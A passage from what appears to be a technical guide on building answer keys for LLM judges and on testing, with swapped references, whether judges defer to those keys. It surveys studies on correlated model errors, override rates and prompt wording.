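Lin and colleagues present the higher correlation as an advantage because it lets an evaluator choose a judge by how well it answers questions. That is fair, and useful when no other reference is available. But the higher correlation also means that the verdict depends more on the judge's own beliefs, a dependence that a reference is supposed to reduce. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with a wrong reference may penalise a correct answer for not matching it.

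If an evaluator asks a model the same question several times and keeps only the answers that agree, many of the resulting references can still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of a set of medical questions, using the same underlying model. On three standard medical benchmarks, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, all eight agreed on 29%, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

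Telling the model to argue against its own answer didn't help either. That instruction alone changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved evidence against the answer worked better, overturning 14% to 27% of the wrong answers but also 3% to 6% of the right ones.

### A model's answer that a person has checked

A model can draft reference answers for someone who knows the subject to approve or reject. This gives the judge verified references without requiring a person to write every one from scratch.

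Krumdick and colleagues tested GPT-4o's answers as references, using only questions that human graders said it had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 (±0.07) with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 (±0.06) with human-written ones, and the last two ranges overlap. On questions that the judge itself had answered incorrectly, kappa was 0.22, 0.52 and 0.57, so the verified answers gave about 86% of the improvement that human-written ones did. They conclude that checking a model's answers is enough, and that evaluators should do at least this much.

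The saving is smaller than it appears because the test left out every question GPT-4o couldn't answer. On the finance questions, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time. Experts using it for drafts could have approved about 109 of the 160 answers, but they would have had to read all 160 closely and write the other 51 themselves, and those are probably the harder ones. A fluent draft can make an error easier to miss, so it is safer for the checker to work out at least the final figure before reading the draft.

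Krumdick and colleagues also warn that verified references may increase self-preference. They found that a judge given its own unverified answer as the reference favoured its own wrong answers even more than it did with no reference, but they left verified references for later work. The effect should be weaker when the reference is correct, since a wrong final answer no longer matches it. But a correct reference drafted by a model still has that model's method, rounding and phrasing, which may make answers from the same model family look closer to the reference. A simple precaution is to have the drafts written by a model that is neither the judge nor one of the candidates.

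### Another model's answer, or a vote

If nobody can check the answers, an evaluator can use a stronger model's answers as the key. The grades then depend less on the judge's own mistakes and more on the stronger model's. The arithmetic from the previous section still applies, with the stronger model substituted for the judge.

If the judge follows the key exactly and 5% of the key is wrong, no candidate's score can be off by more than five points. The gap between two candidates can be off by up to ten, because on the same question one may get credit for a wrong answer while the other loses credit for a right one. Such a key can separate a model that scores 50% from one that scores 80%, but it can't settle which of two models scoring in the nineties is better.

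Evaluators can have several models vote on the answer key to try to make it more accurate than any one model's answers. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the evaluator pays for two extra models without gaining accuracy.

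Real models are much closer to the second case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

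Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common one as correct. An evaluator with no verified answer would use the panel's majority label as the reference, so the experiment shows how good an answer key nine models can produce together.

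The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of judges, nine models with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Five of them are equivalent to nearly 2.0. Adding more similarly correlated models can't raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped.

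Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the correlation was highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The models look correlated even on sentence pairs that most people label the same way, so ambiguity doesn't seem to fully explain the correlation. Kohli checked the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of the human labels agreed. On those pairs, the nine models were equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, which is better than on the full set but still far from nine.

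Hossain and colleagues found that the most accurate judges make the most similar errors, so a vote among them adds very little. In their test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but not always a better majority. A panel of six strong and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

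A vote is more useful for deciding which questions a person should look at. In Kohli's first dataset, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of those. They split on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on about 251. If people had settled every split, they would have removed about 90% of the errors, but they would have had to read two thirds of the dataset. The models should split less often on clearer questions, which would leave people fewer to read. The unanimous errors would remain, and people could estimate how many there were only by checking some of the unanimous answers.

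### Choosing a substitute

The choice depends mainly on how much checking people can do. Even a little helps a great deal, because it shows which models can answer the questions. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between voting methods, and that is a reasonable start here too. If a model gets 95 of 100 right, its true error rate is probably between about 2% and 11%.

The sample should come from the questions the evaluator wants to grade. Chen and colleagues found that a judge's score on a public benchmark overstates its competence, partly because the model may have seen the benchmark in training and partly because some scores leave out questions the model failed to answer. The evaluator can also use the sample for the test that Kranti and Vajjala recommend, which is to grade it with and without the verified references and count the verdicts that change. If very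 few do, the judge can probably grade similar questions without a reference.

| Situation | What to use |
|---|---|
| A quick check can settle the answer, such as running code, checking units or testing one step of a proof | The check itself |
| A document or record contains the answer | The relevant passage, placed in the judge's prompt |
| Experts can check every answer but can't write them all | Drafts from a model that is neither judge nor candidate, which the experts verify |
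| Experts can check only a sample, and one model gets nearly all of it right | That model's answers, written before any candidate is in view |
| Experts can check a sample and some hard cases, and several models do about equally well | The majority answer where the models agree, and a person's answer where they split |
| Nobody can check even a sample | No score for correctness |

Source passages are a good substitute when there is no reference answer. On 500 pairs in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. If an AI agent leaves a record of its work, a model can also derive a reference from that record. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), this improved every judge's grading of the values that agents passed to their tools.

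An unchecked answer key written by a model is a poor choice if a candidate may be better than the model that wrote it or comes from the same family. In both cases, the evaluator should have experts review the questions where the candidate and the key disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree, since related models can share a mistake.

Some questions should go to a person however confident the models are. If the checked sample shows that models do badly on a topic, their agreement is weak evidence that their answer is right, as the expert-level medical questions showed. If no person is available, leaving these questions ungraded is better than filling the key with guesses. The evaluator should leave out the same questions for every candidate and report how many there were. These questions are likely to be the hardest in the set, so leaving them out will probably inflate every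 candidate's score.

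## Testing whether the judge follows the reference

A verified key does little good if the judge ignores it. Ordinary test questions rarely show whether this is happening, because the judge's belief usually agrees with the key. Lee and colleagues separated the two by replacing the key with a different answer and checking whether the verdicts changed to match it.

### Four pairings from one question

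The test needs a question with a short answer and goes as follows:

1. Take the original reference, r_o, and choose a different answer of the same type as the swapped reference, r_s. Check that the judge doesn't believe r_s.
2. Write two candidate answers as full sentences. One, c_o, gives the original answer, and the other, c_s, gives the swapped one.
3. Have the judge grade both candidates against r_o, then both against r_s.
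4. Count a verdict as right if it agrees with the reference in the prompt, whether or not that reference is true.

One item asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor.

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate answer | Right verdict | Verdict if the judge follows its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
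| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | wrong | wrong |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | wrong | correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | wrong |

Only the last two rows can show whether the judge used the reference. They are no harder to grade than the first two, since the judge just has to check whether two names match. Yet when Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o reason before grading the last pairing, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate wrong.

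Over many questions, let ACC_o be the share of right verdicts with the original reference and ACC_s the share with the swapped one. Each is an average over two pairings, one that the judge should accept and one that it should reject. The measure of interest is the difference:

swap gap = ACC_o − ACC_s

Lee and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the original and swapped references the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap. A judge that grades perfectly from its own knowledge and ignores the reference scores 100% with the original reference and 0% with the swapped one, a gap of 100 points. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0. A judge that accepts every answer also has a gap of 0, because it scores 50% both times, so the two accuracies should be reported with the gap.

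### Thirteen judges on four question sets

Lee and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people and works) and SciQ (school science). They added 452 from FreshQA, whose questions are labeled by how fast their answers change.

The researchers made most of the swaps in two ways. A *random swap* takes another answer of the same type from the same question set, such as a person for a person. A *plausible swap* is a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to look like a mistake someone might make, such as saying that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. They checked the swaps against the judges' own knowledge, so that the new reference would contradict what the judges believed. People also checked the finished items.

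The thirteen judges were three OpenAI models, three of Meta's Llama models and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. They graded with a widely used prompt that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark. This table gives the swap gap, in percentage points, for nine of them:

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
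| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

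Nearly all the judges did well with the original references and much worse with random swaps. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B from 96.0% to 36.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 was the exception, losing at most 2.8 points on any question set.

Every judge lost more points with random swaps than with plausible ones on every set. On PopQA, most judges lost less than three points with plausible swaps, but GPT-4o lost 10.9.

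#### Size and reasoning

Larger judges didn't reliably follow the reference more closely. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap for Qwen 2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. For Llama 3.1, it shrank from 48.0 at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have more knowledge to rely on instead of the reference.

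Training a model to reason at length before it answers made more difference. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B had about a quarter of the ordinary version's gap on NQ-Open and SciQ, though the 4B model's gap on SciQ fell only from 44.3 to 40.0. GPT-5, the best judge in the test, is also a reasoning model. But prompting GPT-4o, an ordinary model, to reason widened its random-swap gap on three of the four sets.

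#### How well the judge knows the fact

The judge overrode the reference more often on questions whose answers it had probably learned well. On FreshQA, the gap was low for questions with fast-changing answers and higher for those whose answers stay the same. The large gaps on SciQ fit this pattern, because school science is stable and models learn it well.

Some of the SciQ gap may come from how the swaps were made. The procedure matches answers by type of named entity, but many SciQ answers are ordinary nouns like "volcanoes" that have no such type, so a random replacement could come from any branch of science and make little sense in the question. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plausible swaps also produced larger gaps on SciQ than on the other sets.

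Lee and colleagues also varied how famous the swapped name was. They replaced references that named a person with either the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views or the 50 with the fewest. Famous names produced much larger gaps for every judge. Fame probably matters because it makes a false reference easier to detect. A judge has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to make it seem unlikely that he played the Elephant Man, but it may have none that rules out an obscure name.

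### Two errors behind one average

A judge can go wrong with a swapped reference in two ways, which correspond to the last two rows of the Mowgli table. In a *rejecting override*, it marks a candidate wrong although the candidate matches the reference. In an *accepting override*, it marks a candidate correct because the candidate matches its own belief, although the reference contradicts it. If β is the rate of rejecting overrides and α the rate of accepting ones, then

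ACC_s = 1 − ½(α + β)

so an accuracy of 50% can describe two opposite judges. One accepts a candidate only if it agrees with the reference and with the judge's belief (α = 0, β = 1). The other accepts a candidate that agrees with either (α = 1, β = 0).

Both occur among the thirteen. The percentages below are from the detailed results on SciQ with random swaps. The last column shows how often each judge accepted the swapped candidate when the prompt contained the original reference. Accepting it in that case is an ordinary false acceptance, not an override.

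| Judge | Rejecting override (β) | Accepting override (α) | False acceptance with the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.9 | 76.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 81.7 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 7.3 | 76.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 85.3 | 16.1 | 2.6 |
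| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 5.6 | 25.4 | 1.4 |

When GPT-4o overrode the reference, it was mostly to reject a statement. It rejected statements it believed were false even when the reference supported them, but it usually followed the reference when that meant marking a true statement wrong. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B did the reverse. Its accuracy with swapped references was 58.3%, fairly close to GPT-4o's 49.8%, but it accepted 76% of the candidates that matched the original answer and contradicted the reference.

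Average accuracy hides a large difference between the two versions of Qwen 3 4B. With swapped references, the ordinary version was 54.7% accurate and the reasoning version 58.3%, but the reasoning version's rate of rejecting overrides was 74 points lower and its rate of accepting overrides was 67 points higher. The 30B model shows a weaker form of the same pattern. Even GPT-5's few errors were mostly acceptances, though about half of the 8.2% would probably have occurred anyway, since it accepted 4.8% of wrong candidates with the original reference.

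That last column matters even more for plausible swaps. On SciQ, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 59.2% of the candidates that contradicted a plausible swapped reference. But it also accepted 30.6% of the plausible wrong candidates when the prompt contained the original reference, even though both that reference and its own knowledge contradicted them. Only the difference of about 29 points is good evidence of override. The rest is leniency, or a failure to notice that two similar answers differ.

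#### Which error lets shared mistakes through

When a candidate makes the same mistake as the judge, it agrees with the judge and disagrees with the reference. The same is true when c_o is paired with r_s, so overriding the reference to accept the candidate is the error that causes shared mistakes to be marked correct.

By this standard, GPT-4o is a better judge than its gap suggests. It rejected between 85.5% and 99.5% of candidate answers that matched its own belief but contradicted the reference, depending on the question set and the type of swap. When it overrides the reference to reject an answer, it penalises models more knowledgeable than itself.

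The earlier formula for judged scores can take both errors into account:

judged score − true score = α × (mistakes shared with the judge) − β × (correct answers where the judge is wrong)

Here are the three invented candidates from before, graded by judges with the SciQ override rates of GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B, assuming the judges make no other errors.

| Candidate | True score | GPT-4o's rates | Rates of Qwen 3 4B, reasoning |
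|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, same family as the judge | 50 | 50 | 66 |
| Weaker model, unrelated | 50 | 47 | 60 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 72 | 92 |

The first judge scores the strongest candidate 18 points too low and the others about right. The second scores the strongest candidate about right and the weak ones 10 to 16 points too high. A single swap gap would not show which of these errors to expect.

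These override rates come from random swaps, which can produce implausible keys, such as one that names an actor as Mowgli's enemy. Real keys seldom contain errors like that, so the rates for an ordinary key could be far lower.

### When the judge is the one that is wrong

In the random and plausible swaps, the reference is false and the judge can generally answer the question correctly without it. In normal use, the reference is usually right, and it contradicts the judge because the judge is mistaken. One of Lee and colleagues' conditions comes close to normal use.

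The test used questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, where the reference had "separationism". NQ-Open had between 118 and 453 such questions per judge. The swap gap was close to zero.

Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with their beliefs, so the failures elsewhere come from the conflict and not from an inability to follow instructions. That's a fair reading of the swapped half of the comparison, but the *original* reference contradicts the judge in this condition. A judge that always followed its belief would score 0% with the original reference and 100% with its own answer as the reference, a gap of −100. A gap near zero means the judges followed a reference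 they disagreed with about as well as one they agreed with.

So the judges seem to have overridden very few references when the contradiction arose naturally. On the same question set, GPT-4o's gap was 37.3 points for random swaps and 13.0 for plausible ones. The result for natural contradictions also fits the large improvement Krumdick and colleagues saw when they gave GPT-4o correct references for questions it had failed.

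A judge might accept the reference more easily when its own answer is wrong, for at least two reasons. Its wrong answer may be little more than a guess, as Roytburg and colleagues' results on self-preference suggest. It may also recognise the right answer when it sees it, as people often do. In either case, tests that swap in wrong keys on questions the judge can answer correctly would overstate how often it overrides a correct key.

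#### Evidence from question answering

Researchers have studied the same conflict for longer in models that answer questions from a document. The document plays the role of the reference, and a model that keeps its own answer is overriding the document.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) aimed to replace artificial conflicts with natural ones. They kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. The models, which included Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Longpre and colleagues (2021), who edited false names into documents, found rates of up to 20% on one of the same question sets and 75% on another. The models also differed between the studies, so the type of conflict may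 not explain the whole difference.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) directly compares right and wrong beliefs by reminding models of their own earlier answers and then showing them a false statement. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false statement 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% of the time when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference, but three of them adopted the statement at least 93% of the time, which left little room for one.

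#### Why shared mistakes may still be the hard case

Kortukov and colleagues also found that in the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one model answered that Beyoncé headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, and it kept that answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and mentioned Beyoncé as a guest.

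They then tested this by adding the model's wrong answer to the prompt under the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. The share rose on all six question sets for both Llama and Mixtral.

A grading prompt creates the same situation whenever the candidate shares the judge's mistake, because the prompt then contains both the judge's belief and the reference that contradicts it. The effect might be weaker in a judge, which has been told that the reference is the standard and the candidate answer is the text to be graded. Still, the experiment suggests that natural overrides should be concentrated among these shared mistakes, which the key is there to catch.

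A judge may also respond differently to a reference that contradicts a firmly held mistake than to one that contradicts a guess. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it across several phrasings of the question and rejected the alternative. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from a supplied passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted such a belief in an implausible way than if it agreed. The near-zero gap in Lee and colleagues' own-answer condition is an average over every question the judge got wrong, and the judge may have been unsure about most of them, so the average could hide a larger gap on a small group of firmly held misconceptions.

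### Is it wrong to refuse an absurd reference?

One objection to the random-swap test is that it penalizes judges for noticing an obvious error. A teacher who found "Bing Russell" in the answer key for a question about *The Jungle Book* would assume that someone had pasted the wrong line, and would have no good reason to fail students who wrote "Shere Khan". On this view, a judge with a gap of zero is one that will grade against any reference, however wrong.

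Lee and colleagues concede that the swaps can look implausible, but say they need them to create a controlled conflict between the reference and the judge's stored knowledge. They also argue that a judge in reference-based grading should apply the reference even when it conflicts with that knowledge, so they consider a failure under a swapped reference a limitation of the judge rather than a result of an unrealistic test.

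The reply is convincing when the judge must apply a house rule, a recently changed fact or a deliberately counterfactual one, because a judge that overrides the reference then gives a wrong grade. The random-swap figures matter to evaluators with such tasks, who would have had good reason to avoid GPT-4o.

The case for following the reference is less convincing when the aim is to find out which answers are true, because a judge that is certain the reference is false then has some reason to depart from it. How often departing helps depends on how many errors the reference contains, which is a separate question from whether the judge can follow it.

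The experiments support part of the objection. Judges overrode random swaps much more than plausible ones, and swaps involving famous names more than those involving obscure ones, as expected if they were partly reacting to absurdity. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they told GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage matched its belief, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible.

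However, absurd swaps don't fully explain GPT-4o's gap. With plausible swaps, which were meant to look like ordinary mistakes, the gap was still 22.0 points on SciQ and 13.0 on NQ-Open. If plausible swaps are the fairer test, GPT-4o still fails, though less badly than the headline figure suggests.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, the test cannot distinguish a judge that noticed an error in the reference from one that ignored its instructions. The grading prompt lets the judge answer only that a candidate is correct, incorrect or not attempted, so both judges would return the same letter. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases where GPT-4o had graded correctly without written reasoning but incorrectly with it. In all 50, the reasoning rejected the reference on the basis of outside knowledge. A fourth option for a suspect reference would have let the judge flag these cases instead of misgrading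 them.

Realistic cases can be hard to classify. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether toothache can be treated at home, with "Yes" as the reference. The candidate agreed, but repeated advice from its source document to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues count this as the judge's knowledge overriding the reference. That is correct if the judge only had to check whether the candidate answered "yes", but many people setting up a medical grader would prefer GPT-4o's verdict. On 50 such examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans, so cases like this one were not typical.

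### Judges from 2026

GPT-5, the newest judge that Lee and colleagues tested, dates from August 2025. Later experiments used newer models or other kinds of reference, but none of those described below repeats all four pairings.

The closest test is in *Judges Follow the Reference*, which deals with the values that AI agents pass to their tools. The researchers took references that named the correct value and replaced only that value with a wrong one. On two of three benchmarks, the verdicts of all four judges moved towards the altered reference. The judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

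On those two benchmarks, the wrong values were mistakes that real models had made. On the third, which gave a different result, the wrong values were generated by a rule. The judges had accepted at most 11% of these even without a reference, so the values were easy to recognise as wrong. Plausible and random swaps showed the same contrast, but this setting has no trivia questions or famous names.

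In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The judges marked with no solution, with the official solution, and with a corrupted one that had, for instance, a flipped sign or a result changed by a factor of ten. The table gives the average absolute difference between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

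| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

The human marks reflect the real physics, so here a judge that follows the false solution has a larger error. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models follow whatever solution they receive.

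Their figures also show that this deference was limited. On the 652 questions where human markers gave full marks, the judges given a false solution deducted between about 29% and 60% of the marks on average. A judge that fully followed the reference should have deducted most of them, since the corrupted answer was supposed to differ unmistakably from the correct one. Lee and colleagues would call leaving the marks in place a failure to follow the reference, and it corresponds to the accepting override.

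Some of those marks survived for other reasons. Longer questions allow partial credit for working that the corruption didn't affect, although most of these questions were worth only one or two marks. The prompt also told the judge to credit a correct alternative method, so it had some freedom to depart from the solution. Even so, GPT-5's near-perfect results on one-line facts don't show that later models will follow a worked solution as closely.

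Newer models seem very compliant on short facts, at least when they answer questions. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions, choosing the false answer much as Lee and colleagues made their random swaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false sentence less often when the conversation showed them giving their own answer first. Claude then adopted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the one-third of questions about the best-known subjects, the rates were 71.7% and 71.0%. Telling the models their earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence had a much smaller effect.

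This matters for a common grading prompt in which the judge first solves the problem, then compares its solution with the reference and the candidate. Solving first may help when there is no key. With a good key, it could make the judge more committed to a belief it held loosely, and so more likely to defend it. The evidence comes from question answering, so it justifies testing the order of steps but not yet forbidding one.

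A judge's written explanation may help to find cases where it overrode the reference. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) examined models that received documents contradicting what they knew. GPT and Claude models kept their own answer most often, and in every model tested, answers that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the original belief. If judges behave similarly, verdicts whose explanations dispute the reference are worth rechecking. But the most common pattern was for the model to adopt the document's answer without mentioning any conflict, so a judge whose explanation mentions none has not necessarily checked the reference and agreed with it.

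### Running the test on one's own judge

An evaluator can repeat Lee and colleagues' procedure on a few hundred of the questions to be graded, using the same prompt and settings as in the real run. Plausible swaps are the better default, and they can be drawn from wrong answers that candidate models have given. Random swaps are worth adding if the key contains house rules or counterfactual facts that the judge must apply even if they look odd. The report should give the error rate for each of the four pairings, because the average doesn't show whether the judge is accepting mistakes it shares with the candidate or rejecting correct answers.

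Natural disagreements between the judge and the key need a separate test, which is more informative than the swap test for an ordinary key. The evaluator asks the judge each question several times without a reference and keeps the questions where it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. For each of these, the judge receives the verified key and grades two candidates, one that matches the key and one that repeats the judge's own mistake. Rejecting the first is a rejecting override, and accepting the second is an accepting override. Because the key is not swapped, the results can't be dismissed on the grounds that the reference was absurd.

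It is hard to find enough questions that the judge consistently gets wrong. If it consistently misses 10%, a set of 500 yields 50 usable items. With one accepting override in those 50, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%. A good judge will yield even fewer items, so the evaluator may have to write questions around the judge's known misconceptions. These questions will overstate how often the judge overrides the key in general, but they show how it grades a candidate that repeats a mistake the judge itself consistently makes.

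## Getting the judge to defer to the reference

If a judge fails these tests, the evaluator can reword the prompt, which takes almost no work, or use a program for many of the verdicts before replacing the judge. Training a model to compare answers takes much more work.

### Telling the judge not to check the answer

The easiest method is to instruct the judge to defer. In *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for graders that use references, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tell the judge, "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself". They also tell it to ignore mistakes in the candidate's working and compare only the final results. They used this wording whenever they gave a general-purpose model the reference, so we can't tell from their results how much it helps.

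Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such an instruction with GPT-4o as the judge. To the SimpleQA grading prompt, they added a warning that the reference may differ from the judge's own knowledge and an instruction not to override the reference with outside knowledge. They also tried adding worked examples, asking for reasoning before the verdict, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts. The table gives the swap gap, the accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference was swapped, in percentage points.

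| Question set and swap | Standard prompt | Direct instruction | Worked examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
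| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction narrowed all eight gaps. It cut the random-swap gaps by 30% to 40%, but the plausible-swap gaps by only 5% to 14%. Real keys rarely contain absurd answers, so the instruction probably helps less in ordinary grading than the drop in the random-swap gap on NQ-Open, from 37.3 to 22.5, suggests. Even after that drop, the gap was eight times the one GPT-5 showed on the same questions with the standard prompt.

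The worked examples did worse. They all used the same question, who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 World Cup, but each had a different key: the right name, a plausible wrong one or a random one. In each example, the answer that matched the key was accepted. Adding these examples narrowed the random-swap gap slightly on three question sets, but widened the plausible-swap gap on all four.

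The rest of the prompt can matter more than the added instruction. When Lee and colleagues replaced the SimpleQA prompt with an older one from 2023, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ rose from 48.7 to 74.3 with random swaps and doubled to 44.0 with plausible ones. Evaluators who borrow a grading prompt should therefore test the whole prompt.

Prompt wording seems to matter less when the reference is correct. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared its own grading prompt with Yan and colleagues' on answers that are hard to grade. DeepSeek-V3 graded 81.8% of them correctly with the *CompassVerifier* prompt and 78.6% with Yan and colleagues'.

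### Why reasoning helps with some references and hurts with others

Asking GPT-4o to reason first narrowed the gap on every question set when the swaps were plausible. With random swaps, it widened the gap on three of the four sets, including SciQ, where it rose from 48.7 to 66.2.

The harm with random swaps fits the 50 explanations Lee and colleagues read, in which GPT-4o used outside knowledge to reject the reference. A judge that returns a single letter may do little more than match two names, but one that has to write its reasons is more likely to bring up outside facts about *The Jungle Book* and then base its verdict on them.

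None of these explanations came from the plausible-swap condition, so they can't show why reasoning *helped* there. A likely reason is that a plausible wrong answer gives the judge less to object to, so it uses its written steps to compare the candidate with the reference. The PopQA results fit this, since most of its questions ask "who", so even a random name makes sense as an answer, and reasoning cut the random-swap gap from 27.1 to 15.7.

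Written reasoning is worth trying when experts have checked the key, but with a model like GPT-4o, the direct instruction alone is safer when the key contains house rules or deliberately false facts. Lee and colleagues tested the instruction and written reasoning separately, so it isn't clear whether the instruction would prevent the harm that reasoning does.

A model trained to reason is more likely to defer to the reference than one merely prompted to reason, at least when the references are plausible. The table gives override rates, in percent, for two Qwen models on SciQ with plausible swaps.

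| Judge | Rejecting override | Accepting override |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 16.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 2.8 | 5.8 |

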